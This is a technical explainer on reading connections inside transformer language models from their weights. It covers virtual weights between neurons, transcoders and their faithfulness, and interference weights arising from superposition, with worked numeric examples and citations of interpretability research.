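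The directions aren't random either. The *Primer* also describes how the stream's vectors at different tokens tend to point the same way, and how a few coordinates have exceptionally large values. If neurons' vectors share a direction too, their errors stop cancelling. Suppose that the reader's input vector and every output vector have a cosine of 0.2 with one common direction. This adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to each overlap, too little to notice in the table. But 200 active neurons add 8, sixteen times the random noise. The reader's bias can offset the constant part of this sum, but not the part that varies with the number of active neurons.

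The estimate also assumes that neurons fire independently and equally strongly. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many neurons that seem to duplicate each other, including 105 that respond to the beginning of a text. If ten neurons fired together and wrote identical vectors, their chance overlaps with a reader would add up to 0.36 instead of the usual 0.11. However, Gurnee and colleagues found very few literal duplicates when they compared the weights of neurons within a model. The figure of 0.5 is a rough guide to a random network of GPT-2's shape, and the noise in a trained network could be larger or smaller.

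### Components that erase

Crowding might also explain why some components seem to delete what others have written. Elhage and colleagues suspected such deletion from the weights, and Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case among the attention heads of a four-layer model. Nearly all of one first-layer head's output remained in the stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of it. To check that these heads were responding to the first-layer head, the researchers subtracted its output from what their value matrices read. With that change, the share left in the stream after the third layer's attention rose from 12 to 91 percent.

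If a later layer erased a neuron's output this thoroughly, a virtual weight of 0.3 from that neuron to a component after that layer would leave a net contribution of only 0.036 per unit of activation, no larger than a chance overlap.

Janiak and colleagues showed that the logits can mislead in the same way. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But its apparent contribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so the head was not using the sentence. Across a sample of predictions, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of the first-layer head's apparent contribution.

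The evidence for erasing neurons is less direct. It comes from the cosine between a neuron's input and output vectors, which shows what the neuron does to the direction it reads. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has input and output vectors of length 1, a cosine of −0.8 between them and no bias. If it reads 1, it removes 0.8 of that and adds 0.6 in a perpendicular direction, so it replaces information as well as deleting it.

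Gurnee and colleagues found that these cosines stay roughly between −0.8 and 0.8 in two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Pythia model. Almost all the neurons that activated very frequently had strongly negative cosines, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers. Such frequent activity would fit neurons that routinely clear the stream better than neurons that delete from it only under special conditions. But Gurnee and colleagues listed the pattern among the results they did not fully understand.

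Gated models show a different pattern. Gerstner and Schütze found in 12 of them that neurons in the early-middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they read, while those in the last few layers tend more to weaken it. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons had a cosine beyond ±0.5 between their output vector and at least one of their input vectors, and the share was as much as half in layers 7 to 11. Two random directions in that model's residual stream would have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so neurons clearly do not write in random directions relative to what they read. Of the neurons beyond ±0.5, more than 80 percent write along their linear input vector when the gate detects some other direction.

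The sign of the cosine does not always determine what a neuron does. One neuron in OLMo-7B has weights that suggest it erases the word "again". On tokens such as "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, its gate reading is slightly negative. Swish then returns a slightly negative number rather than zero, so the neuron reinforces "again" instead of erasing it. Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron and their other case studies partly because they expected them to be interpretable, so typical neurons may be harder to read.

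Small cosines can also mislead, because vectors at right angles can still be related in meaning. The gate and linear input vectors of most neurons are nearly at right angles, but in several of the case studies both detected the same concept. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet each has a cosine of 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two input vectors responds strongly and positively only when both coordinates are positive, so it detects (1, 1) more precisely than a neuron that uses one of them for both.

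### When a neuron has several meanings

Even without chance overlaps, polysemantic neurons would leave many connections unexplained. *JoMA* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to both "Every morning" and "In the realm of physics". The neuron writes the same vector whichever phrase activates it. If a later neuron should respond only to physics, the virtual weight correctly gives how much the earlier neuron adds to its input, but the earlier neuron also adds this for "Every morning". Other neurons then have to cancel the unwanted part, so the purpose of the connection is clear only from the whole group.

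*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) makes such neurons more readable by splitting their weight vectors, without running the model. The method multiplies a neuron's vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each vocabulary token. In neurons with one clear meaning, a few tokens tend to have extreme scores and the rest score near the average. The method therefore rotates the vector to make the scores more extreme, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then excludes the tokens it has found and starts again, 50 times in all. Together, the resulting vectors, called channels, closely match the original vector's direction.

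Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of input vectors by having a language model describe each one and write texts that fit the description. For 46 to 71 percent of channels, depending on the model and layer, these texts activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated texts did. The figure was 33 to 49 percent for directions taken from sparse autoencoders.

Virtual weights can be split in the same way, because a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. A weight of 0.3 might be the sum of 0.4 through the reader's channel for physics and −0.1 through its channel for mornings. That would show which of the reader's meanings the source supports, but chance overlaps would remain, since each channel is still a direction in the same crowded stream. Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method only on individual neurons, not on connections between them.

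### Connections with one known end

Neuron weights are easier to interpret when one end of the connection already has a clear meaning. The unembedding matrix provides such an end, because each of its outputs corresponds to a token. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied this matrix by the output vectors of neurons in GPT-2 medium. They found one neuron that raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening bracket. Neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens become more common after the middle of the network. At the very end, neurons that suppress such sets become much more common instead. The same shift appeared in all five versions of GPT-2 medium, which differed only in their random starting weights.

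An attention head can also serve as the known end of a connection, because many heads attend to the first token when their function doesn't apply. The vector that a head moves from this token is usually small. In GPT-2 medium, the median head's output from it is 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. A neuron that increases attention to the first token can therefore turn the head off. Gurnee and colleagues searched for such neurons by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the head's query matrix and then by the key of the first token. They tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5. When they removed the neuron's positive activations from the head's input, the head attended less to the first token and wrote a larger vector.

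In both cases, the researchers knew what one end of the connection represented and could look for extreme values. In a table of weights between two MLP layers, neither end has a known meaning, so researchers who find a large entry still have to interpret both neurons.

### Circuits built from single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues still took their results as evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. They looked for universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs as neurons in other models of the same design. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal, though these usually had clear interpretations. But universality is a demanding test, because a neuron could have one clear role in its own model even if no single neuron has that role in any other model.

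Arora and colleagues asked instead how many neurons a model needs for a task. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They scored each neuron's contribution to the choice and replaced the activations of all but the highest-scoring neurons with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing only those neurons' activations removed nearly all of it. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features needed to be about as large. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons, and circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger.

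The connections between the neurons were less sparse. Arora and colleagues began with 1,000 neurons, which allowed up to 500,000 connections on each example, and needed about 100,000 of these to preserve more than 80 percent of the model's preference. They found better circuits when they scored only direct connections, blocking the routes through MLP layers in between, than when the scores included those routes. This supports the idea that direct connections between neurons matter, but each score also depends on the source's activation and on quantities frozen at their values for one input, so the researchers never had to find the circuit from the virtual weights alone.

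They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

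Single neurons can therefore have clear and important roles, but these 23 are a favourable selection, and the researchers had also removed 12 neurons that were active in every task. In the circuit for subject-verb agreement, one of the neurons they considered most relevant activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. Even their small circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so the same team developed *ADAG* (2026), which groups and describes them automatically.

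Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits also vary widely between examples. For each example of a task, they selected the highest-scoring 10 percent of neurons. Typically, only about 4 percent of those neurons were selected for at least half of the task's examples. These recurring neurons were specific to the task. Removing them reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing the recurring neurons of other tasks did. So a small group of neurons can carry what the examples share, as in the agreement circuit, while each example also uses thousands of others.

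This variation limits what a fixed table of neuron weights can explain, because the rows and columns that matter change with each example and finding them requires running the model. Neurons are therefore a poor choice for reading connections from the weights alone, though they are reasonable for tracing one prompt and avoid the errors of a trained substitute. Learned features may have clearer meanings, but they do not necessarily make circuits more stable. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, the circuits were only slightly more consistent than those made of neurons.

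## How do transcoders give connections that hold for every input?

The features of a sparse autoencoder usually have clearer meanings than neurons, but they have no fixed connections across an MLP layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs a vector from itself through a wide layer of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each of these units, or features, has an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Suppose an analyst trains one autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and wants to know how strongly feature i before the layer drives feature j after it. For a small change, the effect is

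```
z_i · (e_jᵀ J(x) d_i)        where  J(x) = W_out S(x) W_in
```

Here z_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its decoder vector, and e_j is the encoder vector of feature j. J(x) is the MLP layer's derivative, which changes with the input because the neurons' slopes S(x) change with it.

Even two ReLU neurons are enough to make the connection's sign unpredictable. Let each unit of feature i add 2 to the first neuron's input and 1 to the second's, and let feature j read the first neuron's output with weight 3 and the second's with weight −4:

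| Active neurons | Effect of i on j, per unit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Second only | 1 × (−4) = −4 |
| Both | 6 − 4 = 2 |

A real layer has thousands of neurons, and a feature may act through many of them. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) concluded that no connection through an ordinary MLP layer is the same for every input, so an analyst can only approximate the connection for small changes around one input.

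### Replacing the layer

A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP layer. It has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the layer's input and learns to produce the layer's output:

```
z     =  ReLU(W_in x + b_in)
T(x)  =  W_out z + b_out

loss  =  ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖²  +  λ Σ_i z_i
```

Row i of W_in is the encoder vector e_i, and column i of W_out is the decoder vector d_i. The first term of the loss penalises any difference from the real layer's output. The second penalises feature activity, so the transcoder learns to use few features for each input. A larger λ makes the features sparser but its imitation of the layer less accurate. Training the transcoder doesn't change the language model's weights.

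A transcoder has an activation function, just like the MLP layer it replaces. Ge and colleagues argue that the replacement still helps because sparsity gives the transcoder interpretable units, so the analysis can stop at each one. To link two autoencoder features across an MLP layer, an analyst has to go through all the neurons in between. Transcoder features replace those neurons and become the endpoints of the connections, which leaves only linear steps between one feature's output and the next feature's input.

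### Activation times weight

Transcoder features in different layers connect through the residual stream as neurons do, so the input to feature j contains the activation of an earlier feature i times a virtual weight:

```
e_jᵀ x + b_j  =  z_i (d_i · e_j)  +  contributions of everything else  +  b_j
```

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this factorisation to separate the activation z_i, which depends on the input, from the virtual weight d_i · e_j, which is the same for every input. Gradients mix the two together. Dunefsky had described the method in a forum post on 30 April 2024. Ge and colleagues derived the same factorisation in parallel and called the constant part "edge invariance".

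As with neurons, the weight is constant only up to the normalisation scale, and it covers only the direct path.

The weight between two features is the same for every input, but its effect on the target feature can vary. Suppose the weight from i to j is 0.4 and feature j has a bias of −1.5. If i has activation 5, it contributes 2, and j has an activation of 0.5. If i has activation 1, it contributes only 0.4, and j is inactive. j is also inactive if i has activation 5 but another feature contributes −1. Ge and colleagues therefore expect a source that activated a target on one text to activate it on another, unless features with negative weights suppress the target.

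"Input-invariant" means that the number 0.4 is the same on all three inputs and on any other. We still need data to find out whether i is ever active, and whether it is active on any text where j could respond.

The size of the weight also depends on how the encoder and decoder vectors are scaled, which is a convention. Doubling a feature's decoder vector while halving its encoder vector and bias leaves the transcoder's output unchanged, but it doubles every weight out of the feature and halves every weight into it. Weights from different features are comparable only if the transcoder fixes the lengths of either its encoder vectors or its decoder vectors.

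### Connections through attention heads and from tokens

If an attention head carries the source's output to the target's position, the constant part of the connection becomes e_jᵀ W_OV d_i, and the head's attention share is a second input-dependent factor. An analyst tracing a circuit backwards can compute W_OVᵀ e_j once to get the direction that feature j effectively reads at the earlier position through this head. The dot product of this vector with any decoder vector at that position gives the constant part of that connection. Multiplying the vector by another head's W_OVᵀ extends the trace back through that head.

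Ge and colleagues used such connections to explain a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets, in texts like "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". The feature reads the output of the attention heads in layer 1, and its main source is a layer 0 feature for the opening bracket. This source contributed 104, 103 and 314 percent of the feature's activation at the tokens "1", "2" and "3". The figures can exceed 100 because features for the closing bracket contribute negative amounts, which also explains the high value at "3", just after the inner bracket closes. One attention head carried about 84 percent of the positive contributions, and the negative ones went through the same head. It attends strongly to an opening bracket at first and less as the text goes on, so the source's contribution fades with distance even though the weights are constant.

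The source can also be a token instead of a feature. Multiplying the embedding matrix by a feature's encoder vector, W_Eᵀ e_j, gives the amount that each token's embedding would directly add to the feature's input. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, a de-embedding. It is the input counterpart of multiplying a feature's output by the unembedding matrix. If the highest entries are all years, the feature probably responds to years, and the analyst can infer this without running the model on any text.

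De-embeddings are most useful for features in the first layer, which lie close to the embeddings. A feature in a later layer may depend mainly on other features, so its de-embedding can be uninformative even when theirs are clear. Later tools automate this kind of reading. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such tool, WeightLens, which infers what features mean from the weights without considering context.

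### The first experiments

Connections between transcoder features are of little use if the features are hard to understand. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore rated 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which kind each was. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. A difference of three could easily be chance in samples this small, so the test supports the claim that transcoder features are about as interpretable as autoencoder features, but not that they are more interpretable.

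In a harder test, a set of blind case studies, the researchers had to guess what a feature responded to without reading the texts that activated it. They could only follow its connections back to earlier features and tokens. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they guessed semicolons in academic citations, such as the one between two references in the same pair of brackets, and then confirmed this by reading the texts.

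This is good evidence that the connections carry real information, since a citation semicolon is too specific to guess by luck. But some of the nine blind case studies the researchers reported were failures. Their procedure also used activations from the hidden texts to decide which connections to follow, so it didn't rely on the weights alone.

Dunefsky and colleagues also re-examined a circuit that Michael Hanna and colleagues had traced in 2023. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1737 to the year 17", GPT-2 small prefers two-digit endings greater than 37. Dunefsky's group used de-embeddings to find which starting years activate individual transcoder features, and compared them with the end years that each feature promotes. They then kept only the highest-ranked features of one MLP layer and measured how well the model still preferred later years. They repeated the test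 with the layer's neurons.

Small sets of transcoder features performed better than equally small sets of neurons, but adding the 24th feature made performance worse. A feature can rank highly because it strongly affects the logits, even if it pushes them in the wrong direction, so adding strong connections to a circuit does not necessarily improve it.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used small, old models, and their comparison with neurons no longer holds in general, because Arora and colleagues have since found neuron circuits about as small as circuits of learned features. Many newer transcoders replace the activity penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations. Ameisen and colleagues moved to cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, but per-layer transcoders remain in use. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026),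 for example, traces circuits in the Qwen 3 models with transcoders of 163,840 features per layer.

### Approximation error and fixed attention

A transcoder never reproduces its MLP layer exactly, and the errors add up when transcoders replace every layer. For example, in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts a cell's type from a list of gene names, ordered largely by how active the genes are. The model's loss was 2.48. It rose to 4.63 when transcoders replaced all the MLP layers, and to 12.67 when the MLP layers were removed entirely. The transcoders recovered about 79 percent of the reduction in loss that the MLP layers provide, but the resulting model was still much worse than the original.

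The circuits were partly readable. For a cell from the lining of an artery, Hosokawa and colleagues traced a feature in the last layer back to features for the genes VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, which biologists associate with such cells. But many other features in the circuit responded to parts of the prompt that were not gene names. In a random sample of 20 features from one layer, only seven consistently represented a gene or gene family.

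Transcoders also leave attention patterns unexplained. Ge and colleagues went some way towards closing this gap by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. Feature p at the current position and feature q at the attended one contribute

```
z_p z_q · (d_pᵀ W_QK d_q)
```

to the score, before normalisation, and the bracket is again the same for every input. They tried this on a sentence that mentions "WebM" and later reaches "Web" again, where the model should continue with "M". The pairs that contributed most to an induction head's score combined a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature at the earlier "M" for "the previous token was Web". This is the matching step that path expansion predicts for induction heads, now in terms of features.

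### The same output by another route

An accurate transcoder may still compute its output differently from the layer it replaces. Olah (2025) gives an example in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate, which needs two ReLU neurons per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. But when one input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, makes up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder learns a new feature that detects this input as a whole and writes the entire output for it.

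Nothing in the original layer corresponds to that feature. The transcoder learns it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. Suppose the feature subtracts 2 from the sum of the first three coordinates and writes the result to all three. For the repeated input, it computes 3 − 2 = 1 and correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the first coordinate falls to 0.5, the original layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but this feature alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

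For virtual weights, this kind of error is worse than a poor reconstruction. In the transcoder, an earlier feature that writes only to the first coordinate would have an input-invariant connection to a feature that changes all three, but the model has no such connection. Training loss would not reveal this, because the transcoder's output is correct on the training data.

Olah's partial remedy is to make the transcoder match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. The original layer's first output depends only on its first input, while the memorising feature makes the transcoder's first output depend on three inputs. Penalising the difference in derivatives removed that feature in the toy model, but left some of the others slightly rotated. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition probably adds small derivatives that serve no purpose.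 Cross-layer transcoders have a related weakness. They can rewrite a chain of steps as a sum of single-step connections, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

Such errors are difficult to check for in a language model because nobody knows the true features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built one whose true features are roughly known. They trained a five-layer model with 8,192 neurons per MLP layer on children's stories and allowed only eight of those neurons to be active at a time. In an automated test, a language model had to predict where a neuron fires from a description of it. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

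They then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, to see which would better recover the layer's neurons. They matched each neuron's output vector to the most similar decoder vector, and the average cosine was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Learning how a layer maps input to output therefore recovers its neurons better than learning its output alone. But a cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the transcoder in this test had exactly the right size and sparsity. If a later component's input vector had length 1 and pointed in the same direction as a neuron's unit-length output vector, the virtual weight between them would be 1. Replacing the neuron's vector with a unit-length decoder vector at that angle would reduce the weight to 0.709.

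Nobody knows the right number of features for ordinary models either, and the choice affects which connections exist. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that transcoders for a four-layer model used nearly all their features whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. Many of the additional features were narrower versions of broader ones. The paper's own method, which splits the model's weight matrices into parts, settled at 6,500 to 7,000 parts at every size tested. It also balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders with their standard training, but not when both methods had the same training objective.

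### Transcoder features that are neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Its results suggest that much of what transcoders reliably find was already in the neurons. The paper calls a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors match the input and output weights of the same neuron, each with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

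Each neuron in these models is gated and has two input vectors, a gate vector and a linear vector, but the comparison needs one. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. The positive unit's encoder vector is the sum of the two input vectors, and the negative unit's is the linear vector minus the gate vector. In each case, the neuron responds most to that vector when it is strongly active and its two readings are about equally large.

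Neuron features were a minority of each transcoder's features but fired more than ten times as often as the others on average. Two thirds of the way through the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, they made up 6 percent of the features and 58 percent of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37 and 83 percent. They were much rarer in early layers. Their share also depends on the training method. In the same layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, neuron features accounted for 64 percent of activations in a public transcoder but only 13 to 25 percent in several the researchers trained with a top-k rule.

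Whether the remaining features reflect anything in the model matters more for reading connections. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared. The layer has 20,480 neuron directions, counting both signs, so making the transcoder 30 times wider raised the number of reappearing features only slightly above the number of neuron directions. If two features disappear when someone retrains the transcoder, the virtual weight between them is the same for every input but exists only in the original transcoder.

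They also compared derivatives, as Olah had suggested. The transcoder's derivative scored about 0.3 for similarity to the MLP layer's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the other features together scored only about 0.05. This suggests that the neuron features are the faithful part of the transcoder. However, the test covers only very small changes in the input and, by Olah's argument, a faithful feature need not reproduce every derivative.

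Where a feature corresponds to a single neuron, an analyst could compute nearly the same connection from the model's own weights and avoid the transcoder's errors. But the criterion for a match is too loose to guarantee this for every weight, because a cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of a vector's squared length in other directions, which could easily change a small dot product. Still, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the most active neurons alone, with a trained linear correction to their output, predicted the original model's behaviour better than transcoders did. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP layer's output better, so some of what they reconstruct seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

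Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a Gemma model for units that detect particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase in 76 percent of cases, but this was almost never true for neurons. When the same model translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each also had other meanings. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features specific to red. The researchers are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

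## Why do misleading connections remain between well-chosen features?

Even if someone found exactly the features a model uses, each with a single meaning, some virtual weights between them would still be misleading. As *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains, the features would still share a residual stream with too few dimensions, so unrelated features would overlap, as neurons do. Researchers call the effect of this overlap on the connections "weight superposition" and the unwanted connections "interference weights."

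Misleading connections are unavoidable because the rank of virtual weights is limited. Suppose each of n features should excite only its own counterpart in a later layer. The table of connections should then be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere, and rank n. If n is larger than d, the width of the stream, virtual weights cannot have rank n, so the model must either drop some features or have nonzero weights where there should be zeros.

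### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network of this kind in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It takes five numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature, compresses them into two dimensions with a matrix W, and tries to recover them:

```
output  =  ReLU(WᵀW x + b)
```

When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, training arranged the five columns of W as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. If every column has length 1, the virtual weights WᵀW are the cosines of these angles:

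```
          1      2      3      4      5
  1  [  1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31 ]
  2  [  0.31   1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81 ]
  3  [ -0.81   0.31   1.00   0.31  -0.81 ]
  4  [ -0.81  -0.81   0.31   1.00   0.31 ]
  5  [  0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31   1.00 ]
```

Elhage and colleagues used the network to study how features share a space. Olah and colleagues later treated it as the simplest possible circuit, in which each feature should connect only to itself. The intended weights therefore form the identity matrix, and the 20 off-diagonal entries in the actual weights are interference.

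A different arrangement would not get rid of them. For n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the squares of all the entries add up to at least n²/d, which is 12.5 here. The diagonal contributes 5, so the squares of the other 20 entries must add up to at least 7.5. The pentagon already reaches this minimum.

A ReLU and a negative bias can hide much of the interference. The table shows the network's five outputs when the active features have activation 1:

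| Active features | Before ReLU, no bias | After ReLU, no bias | After ReLU, bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference and the bias removes the positive interference. The bias also lowers the feature's own output to 0.69, but the network can make up for this by using longer vectors.

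When two features are active, the result depends on which two. Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, and the positive weights between them happen to cancel the bias, so both outputs are correct. Features 1 and 3 suppress each other completely, while both excite feature 2, which lies between them. The output then shows feature 2, which is not active in the input, instead of features 1 and 3.

Sparsity makes such failures rare. If each feature is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, 33 percent of inputs contain exactly one feature, and fewer than 4 percent contain exactly two that are not neighbours.

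### Fitting other circuits into a small space

Most circuits are more complicated than the identity. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes how a small network might store any table of ideal weights. Let W*_ij be the ideal weight from source feature j to target feature i, and let s_j and t_i be the directions of length 1 that represent them. The network stores the sum of all the ideal weights, each multiplied by its two directions. Reading the weight from source l to target k back out of this sum gives

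```
W                =  Σ_ij  W*_ij  t_i s_jᵀ

t_kᵀ W s_l       =  Σ_ij  W*_ij  (t_k · t_i) (s_j · s_l)
```

One term of the second sum is the ideal weight W*_kl. The remaining terms are leaks from other connections, each multiplied by the overlap between the two targets and the overlap between the two sources. If both overlaps are 0.3, an ideal weight of 1 leaks 0.09 into the other connection. If the two connections share a source, the source overlap is 1 and the leak is 0.3.

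Olah and colleagues have since doubted that weights always add up in this way. Suppose a network has to double each of two features and stores them in one dimension, as 1 and −1. The formula adds 2 × 1 × 1 and 2 × (−1) × (−1), which gives 4, but a single weight of 2 already doubles both features. In this case the stored weight is closer to the maximum of the ideal weights than to their sum. This is a problem for recovering the ideal weights with compressed sensing, a set of methods that reconstruct sparse data from a few measurements and need the compression to be linear.

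### From a Hebrew feature to toy models

Researchers came to suspect that real models contain interference weights because of a one-layer language model that Anthropic researchers studied in 2023. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's MLP layer and calculated each feature's logit weights, which are its virtual weights to the tokens the model can predict. One feature responds to Hebrew text. Most of its logit weights cluster around zero, but a small, separate group of high weights belongs mainly to Hebrew characters and the bytes that begin them.

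The researchers also trained the model again with a different random seed. For a similar feature that responds to Arabic script, the group of high weights was consistent across the two models, but the weights in the hump were largely unrelated. If the hump reflected something useful in the training data, both models should have learned it.

Olah and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a toy model where they knew which connections should exist. They describe their July 2025 note as very preliminary. The model has the same form as the pentagon network, but it compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions, and each feature is active 2 percent of the time. Only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights, those on the diagonal, should exist. If every vector had length 1, the other 9,900 would have a typical size of at least 0.2, by the same sum of squares as for the pentagon.

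When this model was trained from two seeds, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights were independent between the two runs. Training had been stopped early because that gave a closer match to the language model. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly between runs, and the interference weights became more regular but still did not agree.

In this toy model, a size cut-off would separate the two kinds of weight fairly well. It would not work for another feature of the language model, which responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Its weights to base64 tokens overlap in size with the rest. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model, which has to learn connections between different features:

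```
target:    y   =  ReLU(A x + v)
network:   y'  =  ReLU(W_up W_down x + b)
```

The model compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions. The features form eight groups of 16, and A connects features only within a group, with about a tenth of the possible connections present. Roughly 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights are therefore real connections. In the trained model, the sizes of the real and interference weights overlap heavily, so any cut-off by size either discards real connections or keeps interference.

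This shows that size can be misleading, but not how often it is in practice. Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that produced both the overlap and the other properties they wanted, and the combination disappeared with training to convergence. The base64 overlap may also have another cause. The token "fr" can occur in base64 text but is also an abbreviation for French, so a moderate weight to it may be correct.

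In a third experiment, the features formed two sets that were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Even strong interference between features does no damage if they are never active together, so some of the largest virtual weights may be among the least important. Filters based on co-activation, which measures how often two features are active together, take advantage of this.

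### Two definitions that can disagree

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. The first defines interference as the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight, which is the weight the connection would have if features did not have to share dimensions. If the ideal weight is 0.5 and the virtual weight is 0.8, the interference is 0.3.

The second definition depends on how removing the weight changes the loss. The whole weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. In their toy experiments, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

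The definitions can conflict even for the pentagon. The weight from feature 2 to feature 1 is 0.31, and the bias is −0.31. The ideal weight is zero, so by the first definition all of the weight is interference. But when both features have activation 1, removing it lowers feature 1's output from the correct value of 1 to 0.69.

The weight also does some harm. If features 2 and 5 are active without feature 1, their two weights can together overcome the bias and make feature 1 appear, but only if their activations add up to more than 1. When activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the benefit on inputs with two active features is about six times the harm. Removing the weight therefore raises the loss, so the weight is real by the second definition. The weight is useful only because it offsets the bias, and the network needs the bias only because its features overlap.

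The second definition also tests each weight separately. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) criticises this because weights can interact. When features 2 and 5 together make feature 1 appear, removing either weight corrects the entire error, so testing them one at a time counts the same improvement twice.

Arora and colleagues rebuilt the toy model with 128 features, though they could reproduce its behaviour reliably only by keeping W_down fixed during training. They then ranked its virtual weights by several methods and removed all but the highest-ranked ones at once. Their own method, which learns the ranking by gradient descent, found a subset that gave a lower loss than the intact model. Simple rankings, such as by size or co-activation, did much worse.

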